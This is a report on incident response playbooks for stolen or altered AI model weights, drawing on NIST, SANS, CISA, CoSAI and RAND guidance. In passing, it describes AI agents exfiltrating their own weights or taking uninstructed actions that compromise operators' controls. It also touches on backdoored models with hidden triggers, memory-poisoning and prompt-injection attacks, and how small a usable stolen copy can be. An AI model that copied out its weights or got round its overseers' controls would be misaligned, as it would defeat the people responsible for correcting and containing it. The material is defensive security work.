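# Incident Response Playbooks for the Compromise of AI Model Weights

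## What is an incident response playbook, and what counts as a compromise of model weights?

An incident response playbook is a written set of steps that an organisation follows when a particular type of attack hits its computer systems. A company might keep one playbook for ransomware and another for stolen laptops. AI developers also hold model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A playbook for weight compromise sets out the steps a developer takes if someone may have stolen or altered the weights, the order of those steps, and who can authorise each one.

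### Events, incidents and playbooks

Most of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's guide SP 800-61, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. The guide covers only adverse events in cybersecurity, and analysts often have to investigate further to determine whether one is an incident. Under the definition the guide takes from a 2014 US statute, an incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or the systems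 that hold it. A violation of law or of the organisation's security rules also counts, as does an imminent threat of one.

When a training job reads a file from a storage server that holds a model, that is an event. A flood that destroys the server's disk is an adverse event, even though nobody attacked it. A burst of outbound traffic at three in the morning could be the start of a theft or a rescheduled backup, and analysts have to investigate to find out which. An attacker who holds an administrator's credentials for the server has already caused an incident, even before copying anything, because the danger is imminent. A researcher who puts the weights on a laptop for convenience has also caused an incident if the rules forbid it.

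An organisation prepares for incidents with several kinds of document. The policy is the most general and sets out management's commitment, the definitions, and the roles and authorities, including who may disconnect or shut down equipment. The incident response plan, which Nelson and colleagues call the "roadmap" for building the capability to respond, should fit the organisation's mission, size and structure. Procedures give the technical detail, such as how to rebuild the system that checks logins. A playbook arranges such steps around a scenario so that someone on call at night can work through them. In an AI company, a procedure might explain how to revoke every credential that can read the model store, and the playbook for a suspected theft would show when to do this in the response.

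Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. They suggest starting with the most common types of incident and with important processes that people may need urgently in an emergency. Weight theft is not a common type. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. The reason to write this playbook in advance therefore has to be the size of the possible loss.

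### Weights, checkpoints and where the copies are

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how developers can protect weights, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns in training. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

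A model's weights hold the value of its training, which RAND says cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief may need to copy much less than the full file, which was a terabyte or more for some of the leading models of 2024. Models still perform decently when each weight is stored in 4 bits rather than the common 16, so a usable copy can be a quarter of the size. Many large models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given input, and RAND warns that a portion of such a model, perhaps 25 per cent, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. For a one-terabyte model, 100 gigabytes of unexplained egress (data leaving a protected network) could therefore be a theft of the whole model.

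A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, often with other training state, that the training software saves at intervals so that a run can resume after a hardware failure. One long run can leave many checkpoints. An early one may be far weaker than the finished model, but a late one could be more useful to a thief than the released version if the developer saved it before training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

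RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service customers use over the internet, and installations where another organisation runs the model. A training environment consists of the accelerators (specialised chips), storage, networks, schedulers and accounts that a developer uses to train and store models. Copies of the weights are typically stored in the following places in and around this environment.

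| Place | What is there | Who or what normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster storage | Checkpoints from current and past runs | Training jobs, scheduler accounts, training engineers |
| Research and evaluation machines | Working copies for further training, study and testing | Researchers, evaluators and their scripts |
| Inference servers, which answer users' requests | Finished weights, loaded into accelerator memory | Serving software, operations staff |
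| Backups | Older copies, some of them forgotten | Backup software, storage administrators |
| Cloud partners and customers' premises | Copies on hardware the developer does not own | The partner's systems and staff as well as the developer's |

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, describes inference copies as spread over rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant regions, and as staying unchanged across millions of requests. A patient attacker therefore has a stable target. RAND mentions other copies that the security team may not know about, such as backups, leftover checkpoints and a copy that a researcher meant to be temporary. It cites Uber, where attackers reached user data through database backups in a less secure part of the network.

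The number of people with access to model weights varies, and experts disagree about what it should be. The third of RAND's five security levels should withstand criminal groups and disloyal employees. At that level, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights under a strict limit on output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Lawyers and operations staff sometimes hold emergency access that bypasses the normal controls. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) routinely reads the full weights, so a log entry showing that someone read the entire file will often reflect legitimate work.

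### The kinds of weight compromise

Weight compromise means unauthorised access to model weights, or unauthorised copying or alteration of them, whether the developer has confirmed it or only suspects it. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists the ways weights could end up on computers the company does not control: an outside attacker or an insider steals them, the model copies itself out, or the company publishes them. Publication is not a compromise, because the owner chooses it. The list omits alteration because weights can be altered without leaving the company's computers.

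RAND identifies 38 ways an outsider could gain access, grouped into nine categories, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Most are common in computer crime, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or exploiting outdated software. A few are specific to AI. For example, the LeftoverLocals flaw, disclosed in January 2024, allowed one program to extract private data, possibly including model weights, from a graphics processor's memory.

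An insider can compromise the weights without breaking in. The insider may be a disgruntled employee, someone who is being bribed or extorted, or someone a foreign intelligence service steered into the job. Experts disagreed on much of RAND's list but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An outsider using an employee's stolen credentials looks just like the employee in the logs, so responders may have to act for some time without knowing which one they are dealing with.

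Altering model weights is an attack on their integrity. Someone with write access to the model store could retrain the model slightly so that it behaves normally until a prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase, then put it back under the same name. RAND left integrity outside the scope of its study, but California's law covers it. In the text given by AGORA, unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights is a "critical safety incident" only when it results in death or bodily injury. Responders can replace an altered model with a clean older checkpoint, a remedy that doesn't help with theft. Nelson and colleagues note that backups are particularly important for recovery when an incident affects the integrity or availability of data.

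The newest kind is exfiltration by an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools and accounts over many steps with little supervision. The agent might send out its own weights or another model's, either because an attacker planted instructions in something it read or without anyone intending it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI groups this risk with insider threats. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires background checks on people who can read or write unreleased model parameters, and isolated test environments to reduce the risk that a model exfiltrates itself. The grouping is sensible because an agent, like an employee, starts with access that someone gave it. But the comparison is limited, because many instances of one model can hold the same access at once.

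### Distillation is something else

News reports about "stolen" AI models often concern distillation. This means prompting a model to generate outputs and then training a different model on them, as Toner (2026) explains in testimony to the US Senate. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

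The weights stay where they are. The imitator uses the same service as any customer, but on a large scale. Toner cites a report by the AI developer Anthropic of more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts. The result is a new model with its own weights, which may perform worse than the original. According to ASIS International, a White House memo of April 2026 said only that such products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

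Definitions of weight theft vary. RAND includes distillation because it gives the attacker a working substitute for the model. It also includes model extraction, in which an attacker works out the actual weights from a large number of the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, through ordinary customer access. Extraction belongs with copying because it yields real weights. The practical reason to treat distillation separately is that it needs a continuing supply of answers, which the developer can cut off by closing accounts, at least until the imitator finds new ones.

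### Why nobody can undo a theft

A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. RAND names two other requirements: computing power, at an estimated cost of under half a US cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, stresses that the thief also bypasses all the research behind the model. The stolen copy can run without ever contacting the model's owner.

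Thieves can also escape the developer's safeguards. Safeguards such as request filters, monitoring and user bans run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The model's training to refuse certain requests is part of the weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push legitimate developers towards caution.

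The best evidence that nobody can recall weights comes from open-weight models, whose developers release the weights publicly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how people who have downloaded such a model can copy, modify, host and share it where the developer can't see. Bengio and colleagues observe that hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but determined users keep or find other copies. Theft may differ because a thief may want to keep the weights private, and police might then seize the only copy. But the developer could not prove that no other copies existed.

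A stolen password is a much easier problem than stolen weights, because the owner can change it and the stolen version stops working. After a theft of weights, a developer should replace every password and encryption key in the company, but this protects only the copies it still holds. RAND's examples include a closer parallel to weight theft, the encryption system that protected DVDs from copying, which became permanently useless after its decryption key was accidentally exposed.

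Stolen personal data resemble stolen weights more closely, since nobody can recall a leaked medical record either. But the people in the records can take precautions, and much of the response to a data breach consists of telling them to. After a theft of weights, there is no such list of people to warn, because any victims will be whoever the new holder uses the model against. Unlike a leaked record, a stolen model can also keep producing new output for as long as someone runs it.

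A thief loses some of the advantage of a stolen model over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so the thief may have only some months of exclusive capability before similar models are free to download. A fast response could matter most during those months.

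## What do NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 and the SANS cycle prescribe?

An AI developer planning its response to a weight compromise can borrow from two general frameworks: NIST's SP 800-61, now in its third revision, and a six-step cycle from the SANS Institute, an American organisation that trains security staff. Both are designed for ordinary computer systems, so the developer has to work out what each step means for weights.

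### The four-phase cycle of 2012

From August 2012 until April 2025, NIST's advice was the second revision of the guide, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012). It divides the work into four phases. During preparation, an organisation trains a team, collects tools and secures its systems to keep the number of incidents manageable. In detection and analysis, staff work out whether an incident has happened and how serious it is. In the third phase, containment, eradication and recovery, responders limit the damage, remove the attacker and return systems to normal. In post-incident activity, they report on the cause and the cost, and use what they learn to improve preparation.

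Within this cycle, responders who are removing malware from one machine often have to return to detection and analysis to check whether other machines are infected. The same could easily happen with model weights. A team that closes a stolen account on the research cluster might discover that the account had also read a backup, and would then have to reconsider what the attacker took.

Much of the 2012 guide is practical. Cichonski and colleagues tell handlers to keep a "jump kit", a case with a laptop, forensic software, blank media and cables, and to avoid borrowing from it. They advise handlers who use a paper logbook to number the pages and write in ink. Under the guide, someone who gets no answer from a colleague should try again, wait perhaps 15 minutes, and then call a manager.

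NIST published a draft of Revision 3 in April 2024 and the final version a year later. Nelson and colleagues explain that around 2012, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and organisations usually recovered within a day or two, so it made sense for a separate team to deal with each one and review it afterwards. Incidents are now frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues therefore want staff to share many lessons as soon as they learn them. An organisation that waited for the final review could remain open to the same attack for months.

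This comparison is somewhat oversimplified, because the 2012 guide began by warning that attacks had become more numerous and more damaging. Frequency is also a weak reason to abandon the old cycle for weight theft, which has no confirmed public case. The length of the response is a better reason, because investigators could need weeks to establish who read which checkpoint, while the developer may still be saving new checkpoints to the same storage.

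### The structure of Revision 3

Revision 3 takes its structure from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0), a general list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve to manage its security risks. The framework groups the outcomes under six Functions:

- Govern: setting the strategy, expectations and policy for managing risk
- Identify: understanding the organisation's current risks, including what assets it has
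- Protect: using safeguards
- Detect: finding and analysing possible attacks
- Respond: acting on an incident
- Recover: restoring the assets and operations that the incident affected

Each Function contains Categories, most of which contain more specific Subcategories. All three levels have codes. For example, ID.IM is the Improvement Category within the Identify Function.

Revision 3 is a Community Profile, a baseline of Cybersecurity Framework outcomes for organisations with a shared interest, here incident response. Govern, Identify and Protect serve as preparation, although Nelson and colleagues stress that they are much broader than incident response. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Improvement runs throughout, drawing lessons from all six Functions and feeding them back at any time. For example, if an analyst notices an intruder using a new method to read accelerator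 memory, the people who configure the accelerators should be told straight away.

The profile is a table with a row for each Function, Category and Subcategory. Each row has a priority. High means the outcome is a core incident response activity for most organisations, Medium means it directly supports incident response, and Low means it does so indirectly. The last column lists any recommendations (R) for things an organisation should do, considerations (C) for things it should think about doing, and notes (N) with extra information.

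For example, the outcome in row ID.AM-03 is that the organisation maintains "representations" of its authorised network communication and of the data flows inside and outside its network. The priority is Medium. Note N1 says these representations can improve the accuracy of detecting malicious data flows. Consideration C1 suggests creating and maintaining them with automation and zero trust architectures (network designs that check every request wherever it comes from). The row has no R item. A developer that achieved this outcome would know which machines normally send checkpoints to which others, and could more quickly tell a rescheduled backup from a theft. It would still have to decide how to create these representations and how much unexplained traffic should raise an alarm.

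The priorities in NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 don't help a responder choose what to do first during an incident, because every row under Detect, Respond and Recover is rated High. Only eight of the preparation rows are High. One covers backups, while logs, access permissions and data inventories are all Medium. That ranking makes sense for a company hit by ransomware, which mainly needs its data back. A developer worried about theft has good reason to raise logs and inventories to High, because investigators will need both to find out what left the network.

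Nelson and colleagues encourage such changes and call their priorities a starting point. They also suggest that narrower audiences, such as federal agencies, small businesses or schools, could have separate versions, but they don't mention AI developers. One recommendation gives AI, along with privacy and safety, as an example of the other risks that should inform decisions about incidents.

### Procedures and CISA's playbooks

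NIST left step-by-step procedures out of Revision 3 because, Nelson and colleagues write, the details of incident response change too often and vary too much between technologies and organisations for a single static publication to cover. Revision 3 still mentions a paper logbook as one way to keep records, but it drops the advice about ink and page numbers. NIST now keeps most of its links to further guidance on a website, which it can update without issuing a new revision. A separate online tool connects the framework's outcomes to other NIST publications, including its catalogue of security controls.

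Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever life cycle model suits them best, whether or not it is the new one. They add that larger and more technology-dependent organisations are likely to benefit more from a model that emphasises continuous improvement, and the biggest AI developers fit that description. But a company that has trained its staff on the four phases or the six SANS steps can keep using that model and still apply the recommendations in Revision 3.

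NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 refers readers to CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) for examples of playbooks. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote them under an executive order for civilian federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for those agencies. One playbook covers incidents, and the other covers vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The incident playbook follows the four phases of Revision 2, which Revision 3 replaced. This is awkward but does little harm, since NIST allows organisations to keep the old cycle.

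CISA's incident playbook is much more concrete than Revision 3. It applies when malicious activity is confirmed and the agency has either declared a major incident or not yet ruled one out. Examples include an attacker moving between systems, data exfiltration and compromised administrator accounts. The playbook excludes clicks on phishing emails that led to no compromise, incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour, and losses of hardware that are unlikely to harm the country or the public.

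The first sign of an incident may be an automated alert, a report from a user or contractor, or a message from an outsider who has noticed suspicious traffic. The process then starts with a declaration, which for CISA means identifying the incident and informing CISA and the agency's own network defenders. Teams can track each step in an accompanying checklist, which has columns for the action taken and the date completed.

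CISA's advice on preparation would carry over easily to an AI company. CISA tells agencies to record what normal activity looks like, set up a way to communicate outside their usual network, and test their options for containment and eradication in advance. Agencies with more advanced staff can plant honeytokens, which are fake data objects that reveal an intruder who touches them. A developer could put a fake checkpoint in its model store for the same purpose.

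The playbook's conditions for use fit model weights less well. They would cover an attacker copying a checkpoint, but not a researcher copying one to a laptop for convenience. They also would not cover a hundred gigabytes of unexplained egress, because nobody has yet confirmed malicious activity. A developer would want its own playbook to cover the laptop copy and the unexplained egress from the start, since waiting for proof could give a thief time to finish copying.

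### The six SANS steps

SANS has taught its six steps for at least two decades: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. They appear in Dickerson's *Incident Management 101* (2005), a paper on the SANS website, and Kral's *Incident Handler's Handbook* (2012), also published by SANS, describes them more fully. Kral recommends following the steps in order, because each builds on the one before, and provides a checklist to help a team judge when it is ready to move on.

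Preparation readies a team to handle an incident at a moment's notice. Kral considers it the most crucial step, and covers policy, planning, communication, documentation, tools and training. The team should include people such as lawyers and public relations staff as well as technicians. Administrators should be able to give responders extra permissions during an incident and remove them afterwards. This matters particularly for weights, because an attacker could use the account of any responder who can read the model store. Preparation never really ends, but a team is ready when its members know the security policies and whom to contact, have their journals and toolkits, and have practised in regular drills.

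Identification means deciding whether a departure from normal operations is an incident and, if so, how far it extends. Staff collect evidence from sources such as logs, error messages and firewalls. Kral recommends at least two handlers, one to assess the incident and the other to help gather evidence. The team can move to the next phase once it has determined the scope and documented its findings.

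Containment is meant to limit the damage and prevent more. It starts with short-term containment, which isolates the affected systems, for example by disconnecting part of the network, and continues until none of them can reach an unaffected system. The team then makes forensic copies of the affected disks before anyone wipes them, and stores the copies securely. An image of a storage server that holds a model will also contain the weights, so the developer has to guard it as closely as the model.

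Long-term containment is for systems that the business can't take offline. Handlers remove the attacker's accounts and back doors, install patches and keep the systems running until they can rebuild them. If a system can go offline, the team goes straight to eradication.

In eradication, the team removes whatever the attacker left behind. Kral says this generally means wiping each affected disk and restoring it from a clean image, then fixing the weakness that let the attacker in. The step ends when no malware or other traces remain and the systems are better protected against another attack. If the team can't achieve this, it has to record why.

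Recovery returns the systems to production without causing another incident. The system owners make the final decision on when to restore them, with advice from the response team. The team must also decide how to test the systems, what to look for and how long to monitor them. Kral sets no fixed monitoring period, so in practice recovery ends when the team has monitored the systems for as long as it planned and found nothing wrong.

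The last step, lessons learned, completes the record and helps the team improve. The team writes a report that reconstructs the incident, then discusses it at a meeting, preferably within two weeks, which should cover what went well and what needs improvement. Kral's checklist requires the team to explain why if nobody brings up a mistake or anything it could have handled better.

SANS has moved away from treating the steps as a linear sequence. Jon Gorenflo, an instructor at the SANS Institute, wrote in 2026 that real incidents don't follow one. SANS's incident handling course now teaches the Dynamic Approach to Incident Response, or DAIR. Under DAIR, a team detects and verifies an incident, then works through scoping, containment, eradication and recovery, repeating them as new information emerges. It stops when the team and the organisation's decision-makers agree that they have fully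 dealt with the incident.

Gorenflo describes a stolen password that at first seems to affect one workstation. While containing it, the team finds a Windows registry change that keeps the attacker's access alive, and searches the whole company for the same change. They find an internet address the attacker used, which leads to another round of containment and eradication. Gorenflo says the scope of an incident almost always grows. The six steps are therefore more useful as a list of jobs than as a timetable, and a developer that finds one stolen checkpoint should keep looking for others.

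### How the frameworks match

The table below combines NIST's mapping between its two revisions with the corresponding SANS steps. SANS divides NIST's combined third phase into three steps, according to *Incident Response*, a page of Portland State University course notes.

| SANS step | Revision 2 phase | Revision 3 Function |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify and Protect |
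| Identification | Detection and analysis | Detect, with some analysis in Respond |
| Containment | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond |
| Eradication | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, with rebuilding in Recover |
| Recovery | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recover |
| Lessons learned | Post-incident activity | Improvement, a Category of Identify that runs throughout |

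Identification in the SANS cycle takes place during an incident and roughly corresponds to NIST's Detect, though NIST puts validating incident reports and estimating an incident's magnitude under Respond. NIST's Identify, despite the similar name, is mostly work done beforehand, such as making an inventory of every copy of the weights. A responder who reports that the team is "still identifying" could mean either Identification or Identify, so a developer should choose one vocabulary for its playbook.

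The two frameworks also place some of the same actions in different stages. Kral treats wiping and restoring a disk as part of eradication, while Nelson and colleagues list rebuilding systems and restoring clean backups under Recover. Disabling an attacker's account can be long-term containment in the SANS cycle but is eradication in NIST's. These differences matter little to the technician doing the work, but they could cause trouble if a company gives different people authority over each stage, because they might disagree about who can approve a rebuild.

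In Revision 3, Respond and Recover each have a Category for communication with outsiders, covering matters such as formal notification, public statements and coordination with suppliers. The SANS cycle has no separate step for this. Kral includes the communication plan in preparation, along with when to involve the police. A developer using the six steps would need to add points at which someone contacts regulators, cloud partners or the government.

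### What both assume about the loss

Both frameworks assume that containment limits the loss and that recovery restores what the organisation lost. Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and the Recover Function covers restoring affected assets and operations. Kral similarly describes limiting the damage and then bringing systems back into production. These assumptions work well for ransomware if the company has good backups, and for an altered model if the developer has a clean checkpoint.

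Recovery can't do the same for stolen weights, because nobody can take back the copy. The SANS Institute's *APT Incident Handling Checklist* describes the six steps as appropriate for all incidents, including attacks by well-funded teams that steal intellectual property. That is reasonable only for finding and removing the intruders.

In 2012, Cichonski and colleagues included a "Not Recoverable" category in their scale of recovery effort, with the example of sensitive data that an attacker has stolen and posted publicly. In such cases, they advise the team to launch an investigation, but not to spend limited resources on a prolonged response unless it helps prevent a similar incident. A more senior group might take over part of the work, including warning the people and organisations whose data the attacker stole. Revision 3 keeps recoverability as a possible factor in setting priorities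 but drops the scale. The 2012 advice offers little help to a developer whose model has been stolen, because it has no procedure for limiting what the thief can do with the copy.

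## Do AI-specific guides cover stolen weights?

Since 2023, several organisations have published incident response guidance for AI systems. Much of it lists model theft as a risk but gives far less help with how to respond. The practical steps mostly suit a model that someone has altered or that has started to misbehave, because the developer can switch off or replace it.

### CoSAI's framework

The most detailed guide is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS. Its intended readers range from engineers and incident responders to executives and policymakers. The framework covers only what is specific to AI, on the grounds that NIST and others have already covered the rest.

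CoSAI matches each part of NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 to the nearest SANS step and adds AI examples. The table is a shortened version.

| Revision 3 | Nearest SANS step | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Preparation | Decide who may put new weights into production |
| Identify | Preparation | List datasets, models and prompts; assess threats such as model exfiltration |
| Protect | Preparation | Encrypt checkpoints; limit access to the interfaces that serve the model |
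| Detect | Identification | Set up monitoring and logging |
| Respond | Containment and eradication | Swap in a safe snapshot of the model; slow down access; revoke leaked keys |
| Recover | Recovery | Rebuild or retrain from a trusted baseline; test before going live |
| Improvement | Lessons learned | Use material from the incident in later training; update playbooks |

The preparation examples would all help to protect weights, but the later examples mostly assume that something is wrong with the developer's own model. Swapping in a safe snapshot is a good response if someone has altered the model. After a theft, revoking leaked keys could stop an intruder who is still copying the weights. But the developer's model still works as well as before, so swapping or retraining it would not help.

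The framework isn't consistent about its stages. The table follows Revision 3, the executive summary has five phases, and the detailed workflow uses the four phases of Revision 2. A company that adopts the framework should pick one set of stages before it writes a playbook.

Two lists of incident types also include model theft. The shorter one describes it as the unauthorised replication of a proprietary model. The longer one sorts incidents into five groups (data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction) and defines it as "Unauthorized duplication or stealing of model weights and architecture". That definition would cover a stolen checkpoint, but CoSAI's example is someone reverse engineering a chatbot to replicate its behaviour, which sounds more like distillation. A responder who relied on the example would start by checking customer traffic, even though someone who stole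 the weights may never have used the public service.

The longer list includes alteration as a backdoor attack. It also has an entry for AI agents that take unexpected actions, but its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks, which is very different from an agent sending out its own weights.

The advice on monitoring also concentrates on the model in use. CoSAI lists twelve attributes to record, including the text of each prompt and answer, the number of tokens, the response time, the documents retrieved and the tools an agent called. These would help detect extraction through the public service. A thief who copies a checkpoint from cluster storage doesn't send the model any prompts, so most of the twelve would show nothing. Only the time and the user's identity would help much, and only if the developer also recorded them whenever someone read from the storage.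 The framework mentions network traffic and data access patterns elsewhere, but only as single items in longer lists.

Part of this gap is deliberate. Copying a file out of storage is ordinary data theft, which CoSAI leaves to the general frameworks. However, those frameworks are written for losses that recovery can reverse. Stolen weights are a different kind of loss, so neither kind of guide fully covers them.

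### Playbooks that software can read

CoSAI recommends that every playbook describe the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, the steps for containment, eradication and recovery, and a communication plan. One of the framework's two example topics is "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage", but none of the six sample playbooks it provides is about model exfiltration.

The samples use CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format that OASIS also maintains. A CACAO playbook is a structured text file that both people and software can read. Each step specifies the next one, and steps can also branch on a condition, repeat, run in parallel or call another playbook. An action step contains commands, which may be scripts for a computer or instructions for a person. A developer could write a CACAO playbook that automatically disconnects a storage server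 from the internet, then waits for the incident lead to decide whether to stop a training run.

The first sample playbook is for detecting poisoning, which means planting bad examples in a model's training data. In one step, a script checks the dataset for anomalies, with a threshold of 0.85. In the next, a person reviews the scores and confirms how likely poisoning is. The playbook ends after this review because it covers only detection.

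The other five samples go on to containment and remediation:

- Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a user's input, a web page or an agent's settings change what the model does
- MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary-looking queries to make an agent store malicious records in its memory
- AgentPoison, which plants records in an agent's memory or knowledge base that a trigger phrase later brings up
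- Poison-RAG, which alters the tags on items that a model retrieves before it answers
- Theft of cloud credentials through server-side request forgery

For now, these five playbooks are useful mainly as flow charts. Software that follows the CACAO format strictly would probably reject them, because they all have the playbook type "incident-response" and contain steps of the type "decision", and neither type appears in CoSAI's own lists of what CACAO allows. Their action steps also describe the work in words without including any commands.

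### The sample closest to weight theft

The credential playbook comes closest to covering the theft of weights. In server-side request forgery, an attacker tricks a server into sending a request for them. Cloud machines can get temporary credentials from an internal metadata service, so a server tricked into requesting those credentials may give the attacker access to any storage the server can read.

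The playbook begins when monitoring software detects signs of the forgery followed by an unusual listing of storage buckets. Responders isolate the affected machine, disable its keys and send the logs to the security operations centre. They then narrow any overly broad permissions. An audit of the storage logs should show how much data left, when it left, which internet addresses it went to, and what the attacker did in each bucket. Finally, the team notifies regulators and customers, records the lessons and closes the incident.

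CoSAI pairs this sample with the March 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank. A former Amazon Web Services employee exploited a misconfigured firewall, obtained temporary credentials from the metadata service and used them to reach more than 700 storage buckets. The attacker took personal data on over 106 million people. The bank had logs of the activity, but no alert went off, and it learned of the breach from an outsider. Capital One had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but according to CoSAI it had not enforced several of the controls, including those on access and monitoring.

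A thief could take checkpoints from a cloud bucket in much the same way, and most of the playbook's steps would apply with little change. The exception is the first decision, which ends the workflow if responders see no sign of request forgery. The playbook would therefore not cover an intruder who reached the same bucket with an engineer's stolen password. A playbook for weight compromise would do better to start from the access itself, such as an unexplained read of the model store, and have responders determine the method of entry later.

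The audit would also need a different test for weights. Counting the people affected makes sense for customer records, but for a model, investigators need to know which checkpoints the attacker could read and whether the outgoing data was large enough to hold a compressed copy of one. The step that notifies affected customers has no close equivalent after a theft of weights. CoSAI counts attacks on a model's confidentiality as breaches for regulatory purposes, and advises companies to consult lawyers about the rules in each country and industry. But in the sample, the incident closes after the notifications, when a developer would still have to deal with the stolen copy.

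The framework also maps the Capital One breach to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Some of the codes the framework lists, such as T1190 for exploiting an internet-facing application, come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The error matters little here, since most ways to steal weights are common in computer crime. Such catalogues give responders a shared vocabulary for what an attacker did. CoSAI suggests submitting cases to ATLAS after an incident, which could help other developers recognise the same methods.

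### US government guidance on AI incidents

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published it as an initial preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, so the details may change. Like Revision 3, it is a Community Profile. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft lays three areas of focus over the framework's Functions, Categories and Subcategories and suggests considerations for each. Weights fit most naturally in the area called Secure. A profile like this can help a developer check for omissions, but a responder would still need a playbook for the order of the steps.

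*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a more recent guide from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, deals directly with one kind of weight compromise. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's current term for AI. The guide sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The practices fall into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) and refer throughout to the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework.

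The guide covers what NIST, NSA and CISA call an SI control incident, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system or its data is the target. The two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. The guide also covers near-misses, where an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but didn't happen.

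NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially channels for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. Agents should reach the network only through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently. Developers also need a quick way to block or terminate an agent's activity, and should write down in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios and use software to enforce those responses.

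These measures fit an agent that copies its own weights without anyone intending it. They fit less well if an attacker planted the instructions, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent that follows a malicious prompt as acting on instructions, and so don't regard its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. A team that finds an agent uploading a checkpoint may not know for some time which has happened. Stopping the agent and closing the channel would be sensible in both cases, but the investigation would differ because an attacker may have other ways in.

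### RAND's security levels

Much of the published advice on protecting weights goes back to a 2024 RAND study. The study defines five cumulative security levels, so a company at level 3 also does everything in levels 1 and 2. Most of the measures are preventive, but the first four levels also include detection and response.

| Level | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A log of which accounts accessed the weights, and when | A team, possibly one person, able to handle a rudimentary breach |
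| 2 | Records of all sensitive interactions that nobody can edit; control of copies across the network, or regular searches for them | Protocols and funding for rapid response; qualified staff on call at all hours; reports of severe or suspected breaches to the police and others |
| 3 | Automated detection of anomalies, such as jumps in traffic or long connections; manual checks of samples; fake copies of the weights as bait | A security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger |
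| 4 | Hardware protection for the logs; alerts based on a comprehensive analysis of them | More experience of the most capable attackers |

Several of these would settle questions that come up early in a response. At level 2, for example, logs that nobody can edit would let investigators trust the record even if the intruder had administrator rights. With regular searches for stray copies, they would know how many places to check. On-call staff could start work at night without waiting for a manager to find someone.

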